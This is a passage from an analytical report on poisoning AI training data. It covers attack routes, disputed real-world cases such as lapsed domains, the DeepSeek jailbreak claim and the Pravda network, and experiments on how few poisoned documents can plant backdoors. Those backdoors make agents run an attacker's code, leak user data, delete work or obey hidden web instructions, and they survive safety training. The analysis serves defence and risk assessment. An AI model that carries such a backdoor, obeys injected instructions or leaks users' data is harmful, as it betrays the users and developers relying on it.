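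Attackers can also lose their access at any moment. After the attack in March, LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on their machines, which makes stolen copies useless. Dholakia and Jaff planned to move to credentials that expire quickly and to separate security scans from publishing releases. PyPI advises developers to wait, for example three days, before installing a new version of a package. That delay would have protected them from the malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx, since PyPI quarantined each within four hours. However, waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

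How much lasting access matters depends on the attack. Gradual poisoning requires it, but a single change can be enough if it stays in the data until training begins. In that case, a hacker with brief access at the right moment may be as effective as an insider who has worked there for a year.

Intruders also leave technical traces that a contractor submitting bad labels would not, such as logins from unfamiliar places, altered files, connections to outside servers and the malware itself. LiteLLM, for example, published a file name and two web addresses that users could search for on their own systems. Such traces can still be useful decades later. SentinelOne connected the two main parts of fast16 more than twenty years after it was built, because its developers had left the name of one part inside the other.

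## The case that open repositories make insiders and hacking unnecessary

Insiders and intruders both need access that a developer can revoke, while someone who publishes corrupted material where developers collect their data needs only an ordinary user account. The argument is that if developers collect enough public material, an attacker doesn't have to recruit an engineer or steal a password.

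*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is an early policy statement of this view. Lohn compares the datasets, trained models and programming libraries that developers share to a public well. A collection like ImageNet, with over 14 million hand-labelled images, is so expensive to build that developers tend to start from the shared copy and add only what they need. Anyone who corrupts that copy can affect everyone who builds on it. Lohn also says that the libraries developers use to download datasets generally didn't check whether a file was the one its maker had published. Those that did check often used a method that had been broken for 15 years.

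Lohn wrote that poisoning of open repositories "seems inevitable", but the brief's examples of corrupted datasets are all hypothetical or come from research. Its real cases come from ordinary software, and some required more than publishing malicious code. The 2018 attack on SSH Decorator, a library for secure connections, was a digital intrusion, because the attacker stole its developer's password. The tired maintainer of Event-Stream, a library with two million downloads a week, handed the project to a volunteer, who used it to steal Bitcoin. That was human-enabled delivery, as was the later xz case, in which someone using a false persona gained control of a widely used compression tool. The closest match to poisoning by publication alone is typosquatting, where attackers publish a malicious library under a name similar to a popular one and wait for users to confuse them. Lohn reports at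 least 40 instances on PyPI between 2017 and 2020.

Hershkovitz puts the argument more strongly. Hacking usually requires a way into a protected system, and propaganda has to reach and persuade people. A poisoner needs neither, and may only have to leave corrupted material where developers will probably collect it. Since a few hundred samples can be enough, Hershkovitz thinks that individuals with a grievance, and not only states, could attempt this. Defenders have a much larger task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, calls it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public datasets and ready-made models it uses.

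All this shows that poisoning public data is easy to attempt, but not that it is likely to work. For years, most researchers studying poisoning assumed that the attacker had already got the malicious samples into the training set.

### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption and found two weaknesses in how developers collected public data.

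Image datasets such as LAION-400M are vulnerable to lapsed domains. The dataset is a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the pictures separately, perhaps years after the maker compiled the list. If a domain has lapsed by then, its new owner can supply pictures that the maker never saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. The paper's text and table give different figures for the share of each dataset that $1,000 would have bought, but both figures are at least 0.01% for every dataset examined. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had lapsed, but new ones were exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of its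 pictures.

To test whether such small shares matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, so the researchers chose images whose captions already suited the attack. The domains hosting those images would have cost $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a safety filter wrongly classify a chosen image as indecent more than 90% of the time.

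They also bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests for images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

The other weakness is that Wikipedia's snapshots keep any bad edit that nobody has reversed yet. Editors often reverse vandalism within minutes, so an attacker would have to make the edit shortly before the article was copied. But the snapshot process copied articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would reach each one, usually to within about half an hour. About a third of reversals took more than an hour, so the attacker's timing didn't always have to be exact.

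From these timings, Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The timing assumptions are cautious, but the calculation also assumes that an attacker could try to edit every article without Wikipedia intervening. Carlini and colleagues expected bans and limits on editing to prevent an attack on that scale. Targeting a few hundred articles would be much easier.

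Carlini and colleagues did not poison any public dataset. Their domains returned an error message instead of a picture, and they never edited Wikipedia. Hershkovitz nevertheless lists the work among "real-world" poisoning cases, and restates 6.5% of articles as 6% to 7% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those two shares would be similar only if the attacker replaced whole articles.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the lapsed-domain method. In one dataset they found a single domain that had a new owner and now served different pictures, but the owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a sample of the domains whose pictures had changed.

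The prices and percentages are from 2022 and 2023, and some maintainers have since acted on the warning. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with a hash of each picture, though three that appeared after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had none. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the tool behind about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. Users may hesitate to turn it on, because strict checking discards a lot of good data. One dataset from 2018 had 3.3 million pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million exactly matched the original file. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing.

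"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes protecting Wikipedia snapshots by copying articles in random order or by holding each snapshot back while editors finish reversing bad edits. The paper estimates that a random order spread over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles from a single malicious edit. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged that the snapshots were vulnerable, but the paper reports no change to them.

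### The DeepSeek claim

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are "already happening in the wild". As an example, they say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator "successfully backdoored" R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, by placing text in public code repositories. Their only cited source for this is a blog post that Pliny co-wrote.

The post, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), appeared on the site of 0DIN, an AI security business. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2025, a prompt that mentioned Pliny by name got R1 to drop its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny say this worked without a live internet connection, and conclude that R1 had learned the jailbreaks in training.

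That conclusion holds only if R1 used something it learned in training, not a web page it retrieved while answering. If it retrieved the jailbreaks, Pliny's text affected one conversation and left the model itself unchanged. The prompt told the model to research Pliny's work, which a chatbot with web search could have done on the spot. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator assert that R1 didn't do this but give no evidence. They could have settled the matter by running R1 offline, which anyone with enough computing power can do because DeepSeek released the weights, but they describe no such test.

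Even an offline test would not show that the repository was responsible. R1 might have learned about Pliny from news and social media, and simply followed a request to behave as if it had no restrictions. It might also have responded the same way to the prompt with an invented name. Researchers could check by changing the name, or by trying the prompt on a model that finished training before the repository existed. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report neither comparison, and they do not show that the repository was in DeepSeek's training data. They write that the models "must have been trained on or partially informed by" it, but they infer this from the prompt's success.

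R1's training data quite likely included the repository or copies of it, since developers collect public code in bulk. But the repository held jailbreaks for more than 25 models, and the post does not establish that Pliny wrote them to influence future training. If the text did affect R1, the contamination may have been accidental. That would still support part of the argument for public sources, because it would mean that one person's posts can change a commercial model. Banerjee and Aarne present this as fact, but the published evidence doesn't establish it.

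### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, also known as Portal Kombat, looks more like a deliberate attempt. The French agency VIGINUM exposed this group of pro-Russian websites in February 2024. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), about 150 sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet The Decoder found that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had warned that the articles seemed to be meant for chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming", and the small audience fits that warning.

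In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the false claims in 33% of answers. Some accounts treated this as evidence about training. For example, the headline of Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data, but the NewsGuard passage quoted in the article refers to "retrieved data", meaning pages a chatbot looks up while answering. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states as fact that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. A test of chatbots that can search the web cannot show that the articles entered the training data, for the same reason that the DeepSeek prompt could not.

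Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute even the smaller claim that the network has much effect on answers. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, repeating each question from two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

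The chatbots never cited Pravda when asked about widely reported claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. All 34 citations came in response to NewsGuard's questions or to similarly narrow ones based on stories that only Pravda sites had run. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids caused these citations. Data voids are subjects on which reputable sources have published so little that a search finds mostly unreliable ones. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as false. In an informal retest later that year, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda sources in the chatbots' answers.

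Data voids are the better explanation for this pattern of citations. If the network had changed what the chatbots had learned about the war in general, their answers to ordinary questions should have shown some effect too. However, a data void and a propaganda campaign can work together. Lawfare blames some chatbot errors on stories that drifted into search results and others on deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does this, because its sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject. But a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some voids even if it doesn't target them.

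The study is also small and provides little evidence about training. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet the published percentages imply that it gave 14 of the 21 answers supporting false claims. Those errors might have come from its training data, but Gemini was also the chatbot most likely to change its answer when asked the same question again, which looks more like guessing than a false belief learned in training.

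At least one developer, the maker of the multilingual model TildeOpen, removed the network's domains from its training data as a precaution (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). But *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a study of Russian propaganda in search results, found that a blocklist of known sites missed most of the documents supporting the propaganda, because such material also appears on mainstream sites.

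### What a publisher cannot control

Site owners who object to AI companies copying their pages have provided better evidence that unwanted text can reach a training set. Some of them use Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), Common Crawl captured 36 such pages in two of its crawls, and one of them is among the 443 million documents that the FineWeb collection kept from those crawls. The researchers expected about one to get through, since 3% of maze pages had survived their reconstruction of FineWeb's filters.

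The filters did not detect that these pages were harmful. Samples from published poisoning attacks also passed at rates close to those for clean text of the same kind. In a similar test by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. So the filters removed most of the corrupted text mainly because they removed most text of any kind. A publisher can compensate by posting more, but this attracts more attention, and the publisher will not know what got through unless the developer releases the dataset.

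The buyer of a lapsed domain can be more certain, because the published list shows exactly which pictures the domain supplies. But the buyer can't tell whether the next person to download them will be a major developer or a student.

Material that survives the filters may still have no lasting effect. Developers sometimes use a language model to rewrite collected text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the unnatural strings that some attacks rely on, but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims written in ordinary language. They also trained models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models picked up the preference, but further training on clean example conversations weakened it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million or more kept less than 15%. If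 that trend continues, the largest commercial models would keep even less, though the biggest model tested had only 1.3 billion parameters. An insider who corrupts the post-training data would avoid much of this loss.

A publisher also cannot choose which developers collect the material. A military that trains on its own sensor images may never use it, so posting pictures online would be a poor way to corrupt the drone in Conti's example unless the developers started from a public dataset or model. Companies in the publisher's own country may collect it within weeks. Lohn warned that the United States, as one of the most advanced users of AI, was among the countries with the most to lose. The brief recommends international talks on which shared resources should be off limits, starting with data for self-driving cars, because corrupting it would mainly endanger civilians.

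A narrow trigger would reduce the danger to the publisher's own side. In the fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, the poisoned coding model adds security flaws only when it recognises signs of American software. Chinese companies that trained on the same public code could still end up with the same backdoor, which would stay inactive in most of their work until someone else discovered the trigger and used it against them.

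## The case that deliberate data corruption is a lesser threat

Most sceptics accept that data poisoning works in experiments but doubt that attackers will use it much, because anyone able to corrupt training data usually has an easier and more certain way to do the same harm. Criminals gain little from it, and attackers can't rely on the result because developers test and retrain their models. None of the incidents that security writers cite most often is a confirmed case of one state corrupting another's training data.

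### Cheaper and more certain methods

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) make a detailed version of this argument in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They ask whether companies should pay for "robust" models, which resist manipulation but cost more to train and usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and attackers send 1% of its inputs. If every attack succeeds, the model loses 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. A robust version is then worth having only if it is at least 94.05% accurate, assuming that all mistakes are equally harmful and ignoring the extra training cost.

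Raff and colleagues put the probability of a poisoning attack on the average company close to zero. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for an attacker who knows only part of the victim's system, and say that one who knows everything about it "probably has easier ways" to cause harm. For example, someone who wants a patient misdiagnosed can change the patient's record, which is simpler than altering a scan to fool the model that reads it.

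The near-zero probability is the authors' judgement, which the calculation can't confirm. They also say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others face a higher risk. Their argument therefore covers the typical business but not the targets a hostile state would most likely choose.

Known attackers have mostly behaved as sceptics would expect. MITRE ATLAS's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026), the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks, includes a case involving Ray, software that spreads AI work across many machines. Researchers found that Ray systems running companies' live AI work were open to the internet. Intruders had broken into some of them and installed programs to mine cryptocurrency. The intruders could also have found passwords that would let them replace the victims' models, but the catalogue mentions this only as a possibility.

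Smith and Ingram describe attackers who made a similar choice in 2022, when they published a fake component of PyTorch, a popular AI programming library. The component collected usernames and system files, much as the malicious LiteLLM releases later collected passwords. These cases are better evidence about criminals than about states, though, and theft is easier to notice than a small change to a dataset.

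Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main threats because ransomware and theft pay better. They do consider one way to profit, in which an attacker could make a model that investors use favour certain shares, and buy those shares first. But the attacker could not predict how far traders would follow the model, and would have to time the purchases correctly while regulators watch for unusual trading.

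Hershkovitz disagrees and writes that criminal groups poison fraud-detection models and sell "data poisoning-as-a-service". The memorandum names no such group, customer or victim. Its sources for the passage include academic papers on attack methods, a web article about the business model and a forecast for 2025. Fraud detection is still a more plausible target than share prices, because a criminal could profit each time the model missed a fraudulent payment.

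Developers can also undo an attack. Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing each picture and its label, so that nobody can change either unnoticed, and returning to an earlier version of the dataset if something goes wrong. In the city example, the team could retrain the model on last month's photographs. This works only if the team notices a problem and knows roughly when it began. If the team retrains on the same 1,000 mislabelled vans, the new model will probably learn the same backdoor.

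### Why states might hold back

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, but in a footnote they agree with sceptics that states are unlikely to put substantial resources into sabotaging AI models at current capability levels. They reason that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build artificial general intelligence, and that AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. States have historically sabotaged military technology, as with Stuxnet, or critical infrastructure, as with the Triton malware, which targeted industrial control systems. If AI becomes central to weapons and their development, which Banerjee and Aarne think could happen soon, they expect states to sabotage it too.

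This concession is narrow because by "sabotage" they mean making a model worse, which doesn't cover a backdoor in a coding model or in Conti's drone. They expect the risk of getting caught to deter states from all such attacks, and they expect states to save their limited supply of undisclosed software flaws for the most valuable targets. They still rank states above insiders and terrorists as likely attackers.

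Their own figures also suggest that military demand for AI was already growing quickly. The potential value of the US Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion between August 2022 and August 2023. Contracts on that scale make it harder to argue that a rival's military AI isn't worth attacking, though they don't show that any weapon depends on AI.

### What practitioners have reported

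Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never announced. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (*Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 2022) asked 139 people who work with AI whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems. Of the 24 who said yes, ten described data breaches or other ordinary security problems, and nine gave too little detail to classify. Only five described attacks on the AI itself, and two of those were poisoning.

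One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. This case, the only detailed one in the survey, supports the concern about insiders but not the idea that a foreign state had recruited them.

Respondents who thought poisoning was irrelevant to them most often said outsiders couldn't reach their data. Others said it didn't apply to their use of AI, or doubted that anyone would want to attack them. Lack of outside access is a good reason to worry less about public sources, but it doesn't protect against an employee.

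Two cases among 139 people is not a reliable estimate of how common poisoning was. Grosse and colleagues recruited through personal contacts and online groups, and fewer than a third of the respondents said they knew much about attacks on AI. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and people can report only the attacks they notice. But it was anonymous, so respondents had less reason to hide an incident than a company making a public statement.

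*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that attackers prefer simple tactics. Gradients are calculations that show how to alter an input so that a model gets it wrong. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved them. They also examined web pages that had confused a security company's detector for phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In the small set they studied closely, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

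This research concerned attempts to fool finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about poisoning, but it supports the general point that attackers choose the easiest method that works. In a 2023 presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Counting incidents

There seems to be no good estimate of how often poisoning happens. The security company Vectra AI reports in *Data poisoning* that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked had a figure. Vectra AI also calls the threat "no longer theoretical", but the first two examples on the page are malware in a model repository and a research experiment.

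MITRE's catalogue, the nearest thing to a public record of attacks on AI systems, held 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, a training organisation, puts the number at 57 for 2026. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit a project with industry partners for more than 20 new cases, so much of the growth may come from better collection, and it doesn't show that attacks became more common.

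EC-Council calls all 57 cases "real-world", but some are exercises by researchers. In one, known as PoisonGPT, researchers edited a public language model to claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under a name that differed from the original by one letter. They made the edit by changing the model's parameters directly and didn't touch its training data.

MITRE also grades each attack technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic test, and "realized" means a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes the catalogue, lists poisoning training data as "realized", which is evidence against the claim that it has never happened. Its *Publish Poisoned Datasets* entry lists releasing a poisoned dataset to the public as only "demonstrated".

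The "realized" grade doesn't require state involvement, and it may be based on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 that learned from conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist and inflammatory messages, and within 16 hours it was posting similar material. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack but never disclosed the technical weakness.

Raff and colleagues left out Tay and other attacks that people carried out by hand. In their remaining cases, mostly from MITRE's catalogue, they found no poisoning by an attacker with limited knowledge. Their table lists two cases under poisoning by a fully informed attacker, but nobody corrupted training data in either. One was a printed patch on a hat that defeats facial recognition, and the other was a leak of a facial recognition company's data.

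Hershkovitz's four "real-world" cases include the research on lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots, and an experiment with a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In the experiment, poisoned data changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients, by an average of 93%, but no patient was treated using the model's recommendations.

| Case | Who acted | Hostile? | Effect on a model in public or commercial use |
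|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Twitter users | Yes | Offensive posts |
| Warfarin doses, 2018 | Researchers | No | None |
| Sabotaged labelling, reported in 2022 | A partner company's employees | Yes | Harm, according to one anonymous respondent |
| Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots, 2023 | Researchers | No | None |
| DeepSeek R1 and Pliny's jailbreaks, 2025 | A security researcher | Unclear | Not established |
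| Pravda network | Pro-Russian websites | Probably | No effect through training established |

The clearest hostile acts in this table came from internet users and unhappy workers. ByteDance also accused an individual, an intern, of interfering with its model training. The Pravda network is the closest to a state operation. Hershkovitz reports more than 1,900 links to its sites across 44 language editions of Wikipedia. The links show that the network's material reached a likely source of training data, but not that it changed a model.

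### What the lack of known cases can tell us

Those who take poisoning more seriously reply that a successful operation might never be noticed. Even when someone triggers a backdoor, the victim may blame an ordinary error. Sabotage can also stay secret for years. Reporters revealed the Stuxnet courier's role after about 12 years, and SentinelOne published its analysis of fast16 after about 21. Few AI models have been worthwhile targets for that long.

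This reply explains why there might be no known cases, but it gives no reason to think that any operations took place, since it would be just as convincing if nobody had ever tried. A better test is to ask how many operations could have stayed hidden.

Suppose each operation has a 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that all of them stay secret is then about 60% for ten operations (0.95¹⁰) and less than 1% for 100. If the chance of exposure is only 1%, 100 operations would all stay secret about 37% of the time. Nobody knows the true figure, and the calculation assumes that exposures are independent. In practice, one defector might reveal a whole programme, or a careful agency might hide all of its work.

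If states poisoned data often, some attempts should have failed and left traces. A labeller might have reported an attempt to recruit them, or an investigator might have found altered records after a break-in. Poisoned web pages would still be in old crawls, where researchers could search for them. Carlini and colleagues made a limited search for lapsed-domain attacks and found none.

Leaks have exposed other kinds of state sabotage, such as Operation Merlin and fast16. Hershkovitz cites the US charges in 2020 against six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other destructive malware. No writer on either side of the argument cites a defector, prosecution or leaked plan showing that a state poisoned training data.

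The lack of reported failed attempts is weak evidence against poisoning, since a filter may discard poisoned text as spam without anyone recognising an attack, and companies have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in. Trials, defections and leaks are harder to suppress, but they can take many years to emerge. The public record is therefore good evidence against frequent, careless poisoning by many states, but much weaker evidence against a few careful operations since about 2020. If such operations are common now, more should come to light over the next decade, so a continued lack of cases would gradually strengthen the sceptics' argument.

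## How much of the data an attacker must control

With no known cases to study, researchers have used experiments to measure how much corrupted data an attack needs. The amount largely determines which routes could work. A stranger with an ordinary user account might get a few hundred web pages into a training set, but only a major supplier or someone who can edit the stored files could corrupt a sixth of a private dataset.

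The share of training data an attacker must control varies widely across published results. One attack worked with less than 0.0002% of the training text corrupted, while another failed on unfamiliar tasks even with 8% of the training examples corrupted. The attackers' goals and the way researchers tested the models each explain part of the difference.

### The 250-document result

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents can be enough, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. They wanted the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

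The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters. Banerjee and Aarne used a lower total of 287,000 tokens in their calculation about filters. With 420,000, the outside attacker in their calculation would have to plant 420 million tokens.

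Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. A plausible reason the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share is that extra clean text does not contradict the poison. In the city example, another 100,000 photographs of ordinary vans would not teach the model anything about vans with yellow roof racks. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

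The researchers found the same pattern in smaller tests. In one, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another, they fine-tuned two finished models (trained them further on a small dataset) so that a trigger would make them answer harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

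Larger models may even be easier to poison, according to experiments by Bowen and colleagues that Souly and colleagues cite. Banerjee and Aarne report that the experiments covered 24 models, and that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data. But the experiments dealt with post-training, so they don't show how a larger model would respond to a few poisoned pages among trillions of tokens of web text.

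The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents was also very simple. The model only had to learn to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, not to recognise a situation or produce anything that works. An attacker could use such a backdoor to make a model useless on a chosen subject, but not to make a drone confuse two types of vehicle, which is Conti's example. The researchers stress that they did not demonstrate a complete attack, because they didn't put these models through the later training that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant.

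### Getting a model to run commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor more useful to an attacker and included the later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used only clean data to turn each one into an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website.

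In the main tests, poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training text, or about 100 million tokens in 500,000 short documents. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could turn up in normal work at that company. With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command in 92.7% of tests, the middle model in 51.9%, and the smallest in 13.1%. With the other trigger, a rare string of characters, the largest model produced it in only 10.5%.

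To calculate these percentages, Hu and colleagues let the model try each test 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. They reason that an agent in use would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. But a rate of 92.7% on this measure could mean a single-try success rate anywhere from about 3% to 92.7%.

The attack became much weaker with less poison. The researchers tested smaller amounts only on the largest model with the rare string, and did one training run at each amount. The command appeared in 0.8% of tests with 50,000 poisoned documents and in 1.4% with 2,500, a difference that is probably due to chance.

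The 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier experiment, but they had only a very weak effect when the goal was a working command, which is harder to produce than gibberish. The comparison isn't exact because the models, triggers and later training also differed, and the file-path trigger might have done better at the same level of poisoning.

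A criminal or spy agency hoping to break into any of several thousand computers might be satisfied with 1.4%, but a military that needs one particular system to fail at a particular moment could not rely on it.

### Attacks on post-training data

In the small datasets used for post-training, a few hundred corrupted examples make up a larger share. In early work in this area, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied how corrupted human ratings could plant a trigger phrase that makes a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. This method is indirect because developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which then scores the main model's answers. The reward model has to learn the wrong preference, and the main model then has to learn it from the scores. Someone who only chooses between two answers also has less control than someone who writes them.

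An attacker gains more direct influence by writing examples for the model to imitate. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents on recordings of other AI agents at work and tried to make the fine-tuned agents leak users' information to an outside server. They examined three ways an attacker could cause this: supplying corrupted recordings, publishing a model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites or tools that a developer uses to make recordings.

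Experiments with corrupted recordings showed a sharp threshold. One set of agents handled customer requests for a simulated online shop and trained on about 4,000 clean recordings. Adding 40 poisoned recordings had no effect, and adding 80 caused a leak in about 1% of tests, but adding 100 caused one in 97%. Another set browsed simulated websites and trained on 45,000 examples. The attack on these agents began to have some effect at 225 poisoned examples and worked in 99% of tests at 454. The poisoned agents were about as good at their ordinary tasks as cleanly trained ones.

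An attacker who tampers with websites or tools does not need to alter the dataset directly. Some developers have a capable "teacher" model browse websites or use tools, then train a smaller model on what it did. In one experiment, hidden instructions in web pages or tool outputs misled the teacher, and recordings of its mistakes became training data. These recordings made up 2.3% of the web examples (1,242) and 5% of the shop examples (200). After training, the smaller model obeyed the same hidden instructions in 92% of web tests and all shop tests, up from 41% and 17%.

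Microsoft researchers have warned of similar attacks on coding agents, which write and run software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of a model can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Three of the same researchers also worked on an experiment, published the same month, which found that a reliable attack on coding agents takes much more poisoned data than the other studies might suggest.

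In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean recordings of coding work, plus varying numbers of poisoned ones. A trigger in a file was meant to make the agent delete the user's work, leak the user's commands or open the computer to the attacker. They tested the agents on tasks like those in the training set and on five public software projects outside it.

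The paper gives poison rates relative to the original clean recordings and adds an extra clean recording for each poisoned one. A stated rate of 10% therefore means 240 poisoned recordings among 2,880, or 8.3% of the total. Stated rates of 25% and 50% correspond to 16.7% and 25% of the total.

| Poisoned recordings | Share of all recordings | Success on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| 240 or fewer | 8.3% or less | 0% |
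| 600 | 16.7% | 33% to 63% |
| 1,200 | 25% | 84% to 95% |

The ranges cover the two models and three kinds of harm, but the researchers tried the lowest amounts only for leaking commands. Syros and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls all of the fine-tuning and then publishes the model for others to download. An annotator or hacker corrupting another company's dataset would have less control, so they may need more corrupted data.

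The two studies of agents don't necessarily contradict each other. The 100 poisoned recordings that were enough for the shop agent only had to work on new requests in the same simulated shop. The coding attack also had some success on familiar tasks at low rates, and it failed only on unfamiliar projects. The studies also used different models and fine-tuning methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from unfamiliarity alone.

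If familiarity explains much of it, an attacker who knows how the victim will use the model should need fewer poisoned examples, because they can make them resemble the real work. That would favour an insider, or an intruder who has spent time reading the company's files. Skill in writing the examples also matters. When Syros and colleagues removed one element from their 1,200 poisoned recordings, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

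### Whether later training removes the poison

An insider's ability to add poison late in training matters most if clean training removes backdoors planted earlier.

The best-known evidence that safety training doesn't remove backdoors comes from Anthropic's work on "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues in 2024. They built a model that normally wrote secure code but wrote vulnerable code when it saw a trigger such as a certain year. A range of safety training methods failed to remove the backdoors, according to the summary in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). But the researchers had inserted these backdoors deliberately, and not during pre-training, so the work couldn't show whether a few poisoned web pages would have such a lasting effect.

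Later experiments have partly filled this gap. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the success rate for the file-path trigger was 92.0% after the first stage of clean post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned heavily poisoned agents on thousands of clean examples, as a company might do with a model it had downloaded. The agents still leaked information in more than 90% of tests in one setting and in all tests in the other. Syros and colleagues trained their poisoned coding agents further on ordinary tasks, which restored most of the agents' lost ability but barely affected the backdoor.

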